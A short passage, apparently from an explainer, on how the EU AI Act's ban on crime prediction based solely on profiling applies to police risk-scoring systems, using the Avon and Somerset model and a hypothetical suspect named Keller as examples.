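Because of the word "solely", the Act permits police to use some systems that assess a person's risk of offending on a broader basis, but it classes them as high-risk and imposes duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. The Act doesn't cover the Avon and Somerset offender model, because Britain has left the EU, but lawyers could disagree about whether a similar model in the EU relied solely on profiling. One side could argue that scoring people from their police records is profiling, while the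 other could point to the recorded offences and to the officer who reviews the score.

The exception requires evidence about an actual crime, which an elevated risk score can't supply. Police in the EU could not use an AI system to predict that Keller will steal based solely on her debts, her birthplace and her car. If investigators had found the company's files on her private computer, they could use an AI system to help assess whether she had copied them.
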